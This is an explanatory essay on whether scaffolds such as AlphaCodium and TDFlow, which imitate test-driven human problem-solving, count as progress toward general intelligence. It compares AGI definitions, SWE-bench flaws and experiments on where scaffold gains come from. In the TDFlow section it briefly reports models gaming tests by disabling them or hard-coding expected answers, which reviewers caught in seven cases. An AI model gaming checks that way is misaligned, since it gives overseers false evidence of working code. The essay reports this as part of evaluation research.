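# Do scaffolds that imitate human problem-solving count as progress toward general intelligence?

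## What is a scaffold, and what would count as progress toward general intelligence?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Developers usually wrap it in an ordinary computer program, called a scaffold, that chooses the text the model receives, runs any code it produces, and feeds the results back in. Many scaffolds follow the routine of a careful person, who restates the problem, plans, drafts, checks the work, and fixes mistakes. These routines often raise scores on tests of ability without changing the network. Researchers disagree about whether these gains are progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the range of intellectual work that people do, or whether the credit belongs to the people who designed the routines.

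Suppose a model has one attempt to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. It writes code that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last item. The code correctly returns 7 for the list 4, 7, 9, but for 4, 9, 9 it returns 9 instead of 4. The grader's hidden tests include a list whose largest number is repeated, so the attempt fails.

Now a scaffold asks the same model, before it writes any code, for several inputs and the outputs a correct program would produce. One of the model's examples happens to be the input 4, 9, 9 with the output 4. The scaffold then asks for code, runs it on the examples and sends back the mismatch (expected 4, got 9). The model adds a line that removes duplicates. The revised code passes all the examples and the grader's tests, without any retraining of the model.

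### Model, scaffold, system

Here, "model" means the trained network with its weights, the numbers set during training, held fixed. The scaffold is the program around it. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, makes the usual distinction that code built around a model counts as scaffolding, while changes to the model's internals, such as further training, normally do not. A model and its scaffold together make a system. Many recent papers use "harness" for the scaffold and "agent" for the system.

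*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) formally defines a scaffold as three procedures, *C*, *U* and *T*, that act on a state *s*. The state holds the run's history, files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. The system repeats three steps as long as *T*(*s*) = 0.

1. *C* builds the context, *c* = *C*(*s*), which is all that the model receives on this turn.
2. The model produces a response *a*, drawn from its distribution of possible responses to *c*.
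3. *U* carries out the response in the environment, collects what happened and writes the next state.

The model does its main work at step 2, though *U* may call it again at step 3, for example to summarise a long history before the next turn. For the second-largest-number task, a person wrote *C*, *U* and *T*. *C* showed the model the mismatch, *U* ran the code, and *T* ended the run once every example passed.

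In some scaffolds, the model's output determines the next step, such as opening a file, running a command or finishing. In a stricter kind, called a prompt pipeline, people write a sequence of prompts in advance and the model goes through them in order. AlphaCodium, a test-driven system for programming contests, is a well-known example of a prompt pipeline.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the choice of scaffold matters. They ran each of five models with each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and split the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them (a scaffold may suit one model better than another) and chance differences between runs. The scaffold and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation. These were fairly small models with downloadable weights, so the fraction may well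 differ for the strongest systems. Still, a quarter is a lot for something that score tables often leave out, and it supports Wang and colleagues' view that a score describes a model and scaffold together.

### The human methods that scaffolds copy

The earliest scaffolds to imitate human problem-solving changed only the wording of a request. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps before its answer, much as a pupil shows working. Tree-of-thought search has it try several lines of reasoning and drop the unpromising ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of such systems by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), classes these methods as solutions to a problem of expression. Better wording can draw out what a model is able to do, but it cannot supply missing facts or keep track of a changing situation.

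Later scaffolds took over more of the problem-solving routine, including planning and checking. Wang and colleagues built a test scaffold that gives the model a tool for updating a plan and shows it the current plan on every turn. To check the model's work, a scaffold runs what the model proposes and returns the result, so the next attempt can respond to an actual error. Guo and colleagues treat returning results as the step that separates a scaffold in the full sense from a well-prepared prompt.

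Test-driven development (TDD), which programmers practised long before language models could write code, combines planning and checking. The programmer first writes a test for some behaviour that the program does not yet have and runs it to see it fail, because a test that passes before the code exists cannot be testing that code. The programmer then writes just enough code to make the test pass, tidies the code, reruns the tests to make sure that the tidying broke nothing, and starts again with the next behaviour. Writing the test first makes the programmer decide what the program should do before becoming attached to a particular way of doing it.

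The scaffold in the invented case copied only part of this. It had the model write tests first and repair the code afterwards, but it never ran the tests against an empty program, and it skipped the tidying. Tidying helps people maintain the code later, but a benchmark that counts only correct outputs doesn't measure it. Scaffolds can therefore resemble human practice to different degrees, and the resemblance doesn't show whether the borrowed steps help a model for the same reasons they help a person.

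### Three standards for general intelligence

Whether the repaired function is progress depends on what it is supposed to be progress toward. Three standards dominate the discussion.

One way to measure progress is by how many kinds of task a system can do and how well. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) classify systems by both in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They separate narrow systems from general ones and rate performance as Emerging (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (90th), Virtuoso (99th) or Superhuman. A "Competent AGI" must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues regard the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as "Competent AGI".

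Morris and colleagues think definitions of general intelligence should focus on capabilities, not processes, so their scheme does not rule out a gain just because a scaffold produced it. But they do distinguish what a system can achieve from what its users achieve with it. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best work. A scaffold that supplies skilled prompts might close that kind of gap without adding to what the model could already do.

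*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also considers breadth and level, but sets a higher bar. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

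Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a missing ability. Developers give a model an entire codebase each time because it cannot remember the code from last week, or attach a search engine because its recall is unreliable. The results can look general but still be brittle. By the same reasoning, a scaffold that keeps a notes file for a forgetful model is a workaround for poor memory. Improving an ability that is already strong doesn't help much either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this standard requires parity across the whole profile of abilities, so a system with one severe weakness fails however strong its other abilities are.

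François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to scoring skill at all. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, relative to its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience to the new tasks. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could have been prepared for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. On this view, a high score at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise the score by adding built-in knowledge or training data. A human-designed procedure may raise it in the same way.

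Chollet does not present this as the only correct definition, and others have thought it too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that such a broad concept can be reduced to it.

The remaining standard is economic. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one attempt to measure something close to this. It covers 44 occupations, with tasks based on the work of professionals who averaged 14 years of experience. Adding scaffolding improved the models' results, and a customer who wants a usable report has no reason to care which part of the system produced the improvement.

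Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an iPhone can generate billions in economic value without being generally intelligent. Morris and colleagues worry that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price. The charter's definition also requires a system to be "highly autonomous", so a system falls short if a person has to redesign its scaffold for every new job, even where its output is excellent.

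### One gain under each standard

Suppose the scaffold from the opening case now faces 100 short programming problems. The model alone solves 40, and the system solves 55. (These numbers are invented too.)

On Morris and colleagues' grid, the system has improved at programming. If its score of 55 beats the median skilled programmer's on the same set, it has reached the Competent level on that kind of task, though its general rating won't change until it reaches that level on most other tasks. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, the gain may not raise its score at all, since programming is not one of the ten abilities. A software firm gets 15 more working programs, which is progress by the economic standard as long as the extra model calls cost less than the labour they save.

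Chollet's standard calls for a different experiment, in which the model tries to learn a made-up programming language from the same twenty worked examples, with and without the scaffold. If the scaffolded version learns no faster, the 15 extra solutions came from skill built into the scaffold. If it learns more from the same examples, perhaps because it can test its guesses, part of the gain starts to look like intelligence in his sense, after allowing for the knowledge the procedure contains. The standards can also disagree in the other direction. A scaffold that halved the practice a system needed to master unfamiliar puzzle games would matter a great deal to Chollet but might have no commercial use.

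### Three claims about a scaffold gain

"The scaffold raised the score, so we are closer to AGI" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim of progress is that a system with a scaffold does more tasks than the model alone. Comparisons that use the same model can settle this claim. Guo and colleagues cite the example of SWE-agent, whose designers changed the interface through which a model works with a computer and substantially improved its results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs.

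A higher score on the task that the designers had in mind is not enough to show that the system is more general. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, switching from a scaffold named ZeroClaw to one named Codex raised the model Gemma4-26B's score at finding facts in long patient histories from 0.49 to 0.77 out of 1. But on clinical data workflows, such as screening patients for trials, the same model scored 0.01 under both scaffolds.

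Evidence of generality has to come from held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in building or tuning the system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends private test sets because performance is weak evidence of general intelligence if a system has already seen solutions or strategies for the test items. A task-specific scaffold, one that people built or tuned with the kind of task in mind, can contain such a strategy. There is less reason to suspect this of a general-purpose scaffold, which its makers offer for any task.

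Even with held-out tasks, people can disagree about what "more general" means. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for treating generality as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades a system by the range of task domains it masters. If a team wrote fifty scaffolds for fifty domains and bundled them into one product, the product would rank above any of its parts on that scale. By Chollet's standard, though, it might contain only human knowledge about those fifty domains and no new ability to cope with another.

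The strongest claim is that the gain shows general intelligence is nearer. This is a forecast, so it depends on a premise about what happens next. Guo and colleagues describe one possible route, in which developers train models to do the planning, checking and recovery that scaffolds used to impose. If that works, a scaffold gain could show early what later models will do unaided.

According to Chollet's history of computer chess, however, researchers once expected that a champion program would need planning, learning and the rest of human reasoning, because human champions do. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by other means, and its builders had learned only how to make a chess program. According to AISafety.info, some people at first expected progress in scaffolding to be almost trivial, and thought it might even lead to AGI, but that had not happened when the site published its article.

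## How does a test-driven pipeline work, and how much does it add?

AlphaCodium, the prompt pipeline for programming contests, is a good case to study because its makers published every stage and left the models they used unchanged. CodiumAI, a start-up, released it in January 2024. In *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*, Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024) tested it on CodeContests, a set of contest problems that Google DeepMind collected. Each problem has a long description, at least one public test (an example input with its correct output) and about 200 private tests, which decide whether a solution counts as correct.

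### One problem, stage by stage

In an invented problem, a lift carries at most two people at a time, and their combined weight must not exceed a limit. Nobody exceeds the limit alone. Given the limit and everyone's weight, a program must print the smallest number of trips needed to carry everyone. The only public test has a limit of 100 and people weighing 60, 40 and 90, and the correct answer is 2. AlphaCodium would take a model through the problem as follows.

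1. The model restates the problem in bullet points, covering the goal, inputs, outputs and rules. It notes that people may travel in any order.
2. It explains why the public test has the answer it has. The 60 and the 40 weigh exactly 100 together, so they can share, and the 90 goes alone.
3. It describes two or three possible solutions in words. One pairs neighbours in the queue, another sorts people by weight and pairs the heaviest with the lightest, and a third tries every possible pairing.
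4. It ranks these by correctness, simplicity and robustness, and puts the sorting method first.
5. It writes six to eight more tests for cases that the public test misses. Four of them, all with a limit of 100, are enough to follow. One person of 70 needs 1 trip. Three people of 30 need 1 trip, according to the model, which has forgotten the two-person rule. People of 70, 20, 30 and 60 need 2 trips. Five people of 50 need 5 trips, according to the model, though two of them may share and the right answer is 3. The scaffold then has the model write the tests out again and correct any mistakes. The model changes the answer for the three 30s to 2 but misses the error in the five 50s.
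6. The model writes a program, and the scaffold runs it on some of the tests. If it fails, the model tries again until a program passes or the tries run out, in which case the scaffold keeps the program whose output came closest. Suppose the one it keeps compares the first and last people still waiting, sends them together if they fit, and otherwise sends the last one alone. It has two mistakes. It forgot to sort the list first, and it lets people share only if their total is below 100.
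7. The scaffold runs this program on the public test and sends back the mismatch (expected 2, got 3). The model changes the rule to allow a total of exactly 100, and the program prints 2. The public test now becomes an anchor, meaning a test that every later version must still pass.
8. The scaffold turns to the model's own tests, easiest first. The program passes the tests with one person of 70 and three of 30, which become anchors. For 70, 20, 30 and 60 it prints 3 instead of 2, so the model adds the missing sort. The new version passes this test and all the anchors. For the five 50s it prints 3, but the wrong test expects 5. The scaffold treats the code as faulty, and the model "fixes" it by again requiring a total below 100. That version prints 5 as the test demands, but it prints 3 on the public test, where the answer is 2. The scaffold discards it and the correct program survives.

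The scaffold only checked the new code against tests that were more likely to be right. Nothing in this run established that the test in question was wrong. Ridnik and colleagues chose this method because the model often answered wrongly when they asked it directly whether the code or the test was at fault.

The protection depends on the quality of the anchors. If the public test had not included two people weighing exactly 100 together, the faulty rule would have remained after stage 7. The program would then have passed the wrong test, which would have become an anchor and blocked the right repair later.

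### Why the designers chose these stages

The design relies on an observation by Ridnik and colleagues, who found it easier to get a useful test from a model than a correct program. Working out that three people of 30 need two trips takes a little arithmetic, while a program has to give the right answer for every list anyone might enter.

This is why the model does the easy stages first and the scaffold puts the results into the prompts for the harder ones. The scaffold also avoids committing to one solution early. It tries the top-ranked solution from stage 4 first, but can go back to another if that one produces bad code. At stage 5, the scaffold prompts the model for a corrected list of tests because this reportedly worked better than asking whether each test was correct.

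Ridnik and colleagues saw no improvement from showing the model the last 50 lines its program had executed, its earlier failed programs, or its most recent change to the code. Elaborate single prompts, and chains of prompts without the cycle of running and repairing code, also made no significant difference.

People did all of this selecting. In the notes to their published code, Ridnik and colleagues estimate that about 95% of their effort went into the high-level design and getting the right data to the right stage, and very little into wording prompts. They call this work "flow engineering". Their estimate is evidence for crediting the gain to the designers.

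### How much it added

The usual measure on CodeContests is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of *k* attempts. Ridnik and colleagues used five attempts and compared the pipeline with a single carefully written prompt.

| Model | Validation set, one prompt | Validation set, AlphaCodium | Test set, one prompt | Test set, AlphaCodium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-33B | 7% | 20% | 12% | 24% |
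| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 25% | 8% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 44% | 12% | 29% |

People usually quote GPT-4's rise from 19% to 44% on the validation set, which means the pipeline solved roughly 27 more of the 107 problems. On the test set, it solved about 28 more of the 165 problems.

The test set is safer evidence than the validation set. Ridnik and colleagues point out that its problems appeared after September 2021, when the training data of their version of GPT-4 ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. They don't claim this for the validation set, but they argue that leaked answers would have helped the single prompt as well. That is reasonable, though the pipeline and the single prompt may not have benefited equally.

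A more serious problem is that AlphaCodium uses far more computation than the single prompt it is compared with. It makes 15 to 20 model calls for each solution, or about 100 for five attempts, while five attempts with a single prompt take about five calls. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra calls rather than from how the scaffold uses them. The comparison also can't show whether the test-first procedure causes the gain or whether any way of running the code and reporting errors would work as well.

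DeepMind's AlphaCode solves more problems by making more attempts, with hardly any imitation of a human programmer. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the system uses a model trained for programming contests to write up to a million programs for one problem. It discards the more than 99% that fail the public tests, groups the rest by how they behave on generated inputs, and submits ten. Without the grouping step, the largest model solved 16.9% of the validation problems with 1,000 programs per problem and 28.2% with 100,000.

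Ridnik and colleagues say that AlphaCodium beats AlphaCode's results with four orders of magnitude fewer calls, which seems to overstate both the improvement and the saving. They assume that choosing ten submissions from 100,000 programs takes a million calls, but in AlphaCode's measure 100,000 is the total number of programs for each problem. AlphaCodium makes about 100 calls, so the difference is three orders of magnitude, which is still very large. They also give AlphaCode's validation score at this budget as 24%, but *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports 31.8% with grouping, and 29.6% on the test set. GPT-4 with AlphaCodium was therefore well ahead on the validation set (44%) and about level on the test set (29%). Because the two systems also used very different models, the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from the procedure and how much from GPT-4.

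The result attracted attention at the time. VentureBeat's *New open source AI coding tool surpasses its inspiration* quotes Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, describing flow engineering as a move to a paradigm "where the answer is constructed iteratively". Itamar Friedman, CodiumAI's chief executive and one of AlphaCodium's designers, went further, telling VentureBeat that AI failed to produce working code not for lack of a better language model but "because you need a flow".

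His own results suggest that it needs both. The pipeline lifted DeepSeek-33B on the validation set to 20%, about what GPT-4 managed with one prompt, so a good procedure can make up for a weaker model. But with the same procedure GPT-4 solved 44% and GPT-3.5 only 25%. (The company, since renamed Qodo, reports gains with later models too, including a rise from 55% to 78% with OpenAI's o1, according to Qodo's *AlphaCodium* page.)

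### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

Contest problems are short and self-contained, and they come with a public test. Most programming work means changing a large body of existing code, and the programmer first has to find the relevant lines. SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known benchmark for this kind of work. Its 2,294 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts with an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have already resolved. The system receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it has to produce a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

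Two groups of tests then check the patch. The first group fails on the old code and should pass if the patch resolves the issue. The second, the regression tests, passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything. In the standard setting, the system doesn't see either group. SWE-bench Lite is a 300-problem subset that is cheaper to run. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI published in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and filtered out those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

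They didn't catch everything. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details of the original fix that a correct solution needn't share. For example, the tests for one problem from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct solution fails if it uses a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour the issue didn't describe. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

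The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model struggled with them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. So a system that meets every requirement stated in the issue could still fail about one problem in six.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the original fixes or exact details of certain problems. In one run, GPT-5.2 recalled from a project's release notes a parameter that the hidden tests required but the issue did not clearly specify. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although it had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty.

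Other errors make scores too high. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the grader runs only the test files that the original developers changed, so a patch can break something else and still pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed on Verified were wrong.

A project may still reject correct code. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), for which four developers who maintain three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. METR doesn't interpret this as a basic limit on the systems' abilities, because the systems had no chance to respond to the reviewers'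 comments, as a human developer would have.

### TDFlow

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) applied the test-driven idea to SWE-bench by showing the system the tests. Its scaffold divides the work among four sub-agents, each a model working on one part of the job with its own instructions and tools.

- Generate Tests writes tests from the issue when no person has supplied any. It can run them, and its instructions say that they should fail at this point.
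- Explore Files reads the code and proposes a patch. It can view files, search for keywords and list folders, but it can't edit anything or run commands.
- Revise Patch repairs a patch that doesn't fit the code, usually because it misquotes the surrounding lines. Its instructions forbid it to alter the new code itself.
- Debug One investigates a single failing test with a debugger, a tool that pauses a program partway through and shows the values it is working with. It then writes a report on the cause.

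The scaffold runs the failing tests and gives Explore Files the issue, the tests' code and their error messages. When Explore Files returns a patch, the scaffold applies it and runs all the tests. It sends each failing test to its own copy of Debug One, up to 18 copies. Explore Files then receives every earlier patch, with the tests it failed and the reports on them, and writes a new patch for the original code. If no patch has fully succeeded after ten rounds, the scaffold picks the one that passes the most new tests without breaking an old one. The model decides what to look at within each stage, which it doesn't do in AlphaCodium, but people fixed the stages and their order.

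The restrictions also make cheating harder. A system whose only goal is to pass tests may disable them, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Han and colleagues blocked changes to the test folders and had three programmers look for such tricks by hand. The programmers found seven cases across both benchmarks, and the results count all seven as failures.

Han and colleagues compared TDFlow with other systems on SWE-bench Lite, giving each one GPT-4.1 and human-written tests. TDFlow resolved 88.8% of the issues it attempted. The next best system, Agentless, resolved 61.0%, and three others resolved between 47% and 50%. The comparison is reasonably fair because every system had the tests, although only TDFlow was designed around them. TDFlow also cost more, at $1.51 per issue against $0.53 for Agentless. It could not run 22 of the 300 problems, and counting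 those as failures would lower its score to about 82%, still far above Agentless.

On Verified, where GPT-5 wrote the patches, TDFlow reached 94.3% with human-written tests. Without Debug One it reached 87.2%, so the debugging stage added about seven points. When the system wrote its own tests, using Claude 4 Sonnet, the score fell to 68.0%, according to the paper's results section. The introduction gives 69.8% for what appears to be the same experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With either number, human-written tests raised the score by about 25 points.

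### "Human-level test resolution"

Han and colleagues conclude from these scores that current models in a scaffold of this kind have already achieved "human-level test resolution", and that writing good tests is the last obstacle to fully automatic repair. They repeated the claim in the peer-reviewed conference version, published in March 2026. But they didn't have any programmers attempt the same problems with the same tests, so "human-level" seems to mean only that 94.3% is close to 100%.

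The tests also give the system a lot of information about the solution. In the Pylint problem, they contain the required function name, which removes the trap. In the SymPy problem, they reveal the two bugs that the issue leaves out. A score of 94.3% with this information is not directly comparable to the 80.9% achieved without it, which was the best result on Verified at the time of the audit.

TDFlow revises its patch until the tests pass or the rounds run out, and those same tests determine its score. The manual inspection makes outright cheating an unlikely explanation for the score, but it doesn't address patches that pass an incomplete set of tests and fail elsewhere. A better experiment would show the system some of the tests and hold back the rest for grading.

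Han and colleagues respond to the last obstacle by looking separately at the problems where every model-written test was valid, meaning that it failed on the old code and passed with the developers' own fix. TDFlow solved 93.3% of these, almost the same as with human-written tests, and they infer that it doesn't matter who writes a test as long as it is good. This is plausible, but the problems for which a model can write only valid tests probably have clear descriptions and simple bugs, which would make them easier to fix anyway.

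The results still support a narrower but interesting claim. Given a precise, runnable statement of what the code should do, a scaffold built for the purpose performed far better with GPT-4.1 than four others did. Memorised answers probably don't explain the difference, since all five systems used the same model. Han and colleagues want people to write the tests and the system to write the code, so a result with human-written tests is the right one for judging that arrangement. The 68.0% result is the relevant evidence about a machine working alone.

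### How far this is test-driven development

Kent Beck, the programmer who did most to spread test-driven development, describes his version of the cycle in *Canon TDD*. The programmer first lists the behaviours to cover, then turns exactly one item at a time into a test. Beck considers it a mistake to turn the whole list into tests before writing any code, because making the first test pass may change the programmer's mind about the others.

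Both pipelines gather their tests up front, AlphaCodium preparing six to eight before it writes the first program and TDFlow collecting all of its tests before the first patch. Neither has a stage for tidying the code. AlphaCodium also ranks possible solutions before it writes the extra tests, whereas Beck wants the test list to leave out decisions about how the code will work. TDFlow checks that new tests fail first, but it starts every patch from the original code, so the program doesn't grow test by test as a person's would.

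The test anchors are the part of AlphaCodium closest to test-driven development as programmers practise it. They amount to Beck's rule that all previous tests must keep passing, although in AlphaCodium the rule also guards against wrong tests. A programmer who finds a wrong test can go back to the specification and correct it. AlphaCodium never edits a test once the repairs have started, and TDFlow has no way to correct one either, which Han and colleagues give as the main reason for its weaker results with tests it wrote itself. Ridnik and colleagues chose not to let AlphaCodium edit tests because each test is just an input with its expected output, so "fixing" one would mean copying in whatever the program printed. Beck warns against the same shortcut because it removes the independent check that makes a test useful.

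People don't always follow test-driven development (TDD) either. TDD MOOC's *What is TDD*, part of an online course, cites a 2017 study in which only 12% of developers who said they practised TDD actually followed it. So skipping a few steps doesn't make these pipelines different from ordinary programmers.

The source of TDFlow's human-written tests matters more. In TDD, according to Beck, the programmer starts to design the interface, meaning how other code will call the new behaviour, when writing a test. SWE-bench's tests come from the same change as the developers' finished fix, so they record design decisions that people had already made and tried out. When TDFlow reads the name `get_annotation` in a test, it gets part of the solution from the person who solved the problem.

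## Is it the human method that helps, or the feedback from running code?

TDFlow gained an advantage from reading a function's name in a human-written test, but that advantage has little to do with working test-first. A test-driven scaffold can raise scores in several ways, and the second-largest-number function from the opening example shows four of them. First, writing examples led the model to consider repeated numbers before it chose a method. Second, the example with two 9s clarified what "second-largest distinct number" means, and would have done so even if the scaffold had never run it. Third, running the code produced specific feedback. Fourth, the model got another try, which might have succeeded even without that feedback.

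A gain can therefore come from the order of work, information in the tests, feedback from execution, or extra attempts. Only the order of work is specific to TDD. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), points out that comparing scores with and without tests can't separate these causes. It proposes the experiments outlined below, which keep the model, task, first draft and total budget fixed and change one thing at a time.

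| Possible cause | What the experiment changes | What it keeps the same |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | Whether the model writes its tests before or after the code | The number of calls, and what happens when a test fails |
| Information in the tests | The expected outputs that the model sees | The task description and the inputs, with one attempt and no execution |
| Feedback from execution | Whether the model sees the results of running its code | The tests, the first draft and the number of attempts |
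| Extra attempts | How many fresh drafts the model writes | The prompt, and the way of choosing which draft to submit |

The existing studies each cover a row or two, and some change several things at once.

### Information in the tests

The cleanest evidence on the role of information comes from *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026), by Liang, Gan and colleagues. They wrote task descriptions that two different rules would satisfy. "Remove duplicates from a list", for example, can mean keeping the numbers in their original order or sorting them. Each prompt contained the description and three example inputs with their expected outputs, and only those outputs differed between the two prompts. For the list 3, 1, 3, 2, one prompt gave 3, 1, 2 and the other gave 1, 2, 3. The model wrote one program for each prompt without running anything, and the researchers checked both programs on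 new inputs. They used 20 pairs of rules, each in six versions.

Qwen3.8-27B did best of the five fairly small models. It followed the rule it seldom chose by default in 21.1% of cases when it saw only the inputs, and in 70.3% when it also saw the outputs. It had no feedback and no second try, so the information in the outputs must account for the rise. But the model didn't use that information reliably. It followed both rules of a pair in only 65.8% of cases, compared with every case when the prompt stated the rules in words. The two weakest models followed both in 11.1%.

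*Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) also reports that showing tests in the prompt raised accuracy for every model in the study, even when the instructions said the tests were for evaluation. A pipeline that puts tests in its prompts may therefore gain accuracy before it runs any code.

A test that is good at catching mistakes isn't necessarily good at explaining a task. Liang and colleagues assembled sets of three tests for each of 180 problems, choosing "strong" sets that caught many faulty programs and "weak" sets that caught few. On a separate collection of faulty programs, the strong sets caught 30.3 percentage points more of the programs than the weak sets. But when the models only read the tests before writing code, the strong sets changed their success rate by between −0.6 and +1.1 points, which is not a clear difference. A test's greater ability to catch mistakes may be of little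 use until someone runs the test.

### Order of work

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, asked whether a model writes worse tests after seeing faulty code. They collected wrong programs that five models had written for three sets of programming tasks, excluding programs that failed more than half of the reference tests. The model then wrote tests either in a conversation that continued from the faulty program or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

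Tests written in the fresh conversation detected about 25% of the faults, and tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. The gap appeared in all five models, with or without built-in reasoning. In related comparisons, prompting the model to think step by step or re-examine its own tests didn't remove the disadvantage of seeing the code. Tests written from the description alone often exercised the faulty behaviour less but caught more faults. This suggests that a model that has seen faulty code can still write a test that reaches the fault, but with the wrong expected answer.

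This is evidence that it helps to keep the code from the model when it writes tests, rather than that the tests must come first. The fresh conversation would work just as well a week after the coding, because the text the model receives would still leave out the faulty program. Writing tests first or hiding the code would each achieve this. Konstantinou and colleagues also measured the quality of tests, not of finished programs, and only for tasks where the code was wrong.

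In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) looked at finished patches. They ran Qwen3-Coder 30B, compressed to fit on consumer hardware, on the first 100 issues of SWE-bench Verified. They gave the model an ordinary prompt, a prompt that also told it to follow test-driven development (TDD), or that second prompt plus a map from code to tests. The map is a text file that lists the tests likely to depend on each source file. After editing a file, the model looks it up in the map, runs the listed tests and repairs whatever fails.

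| | Ordinary prompt | TDD instructions | TDD instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Issues with a patch | 86% | 75% | 74% |
| Existing tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Telling the model to use test-driven development (TDD), without telling it which tests mattered, left more existing tests broken than no intervention. Alonso and colleagues call this the "TDD Prompting Paradox". They suggest that the long instructions crowded useful code out of the model's limited context and led it to attempt bigger changes. They conclude that telling a small model which tests to check helps more than telling it how to do TDD.

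But the paradox depends on very few patches. The paper's list of severe cases includes four patches, all written under the TDD instructions, that broke every existing test for their issues. These four account for 683 of the 799 failures. For two of the four issues, the model submitted no patch under the ordinary prompt, so it could not break any tests. Those two issues contributed 251 failures, more than the entire increase of 237.

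The map's advantage has a similar weakness, because the model submitted no patch for any of the four issues when it had the map. Alonso and colleagues interpret the extra empty submissions as caution in response to the map, but the model submitted almost as few patches with the TDD instructions alone. They ran no significance tests and warn that larger models may behave differently. The safer reading is that the instructions didn't help this model resolve more issues and the map may have prevented some very destructive patches.

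Other tests of written TDD instructions are even smaller. In SWE-Skills-Bench, cited in the survey by Liang and colleagues, one set of instructions raised Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate from 21.4% to 28.6% on 14 tasks, and another lowered it from 80% to 70% on ten tasks, a difference of one task in each case.

### Strong agents that seldom write tests

A model that rarely writes tests can resolve nearly as many software issues as one that usually does. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined six models on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold in which the model types commands and decides whether and when to test. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the issues and resolved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and resolved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking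 wrote them for 97.6% and resolved 63.4%.

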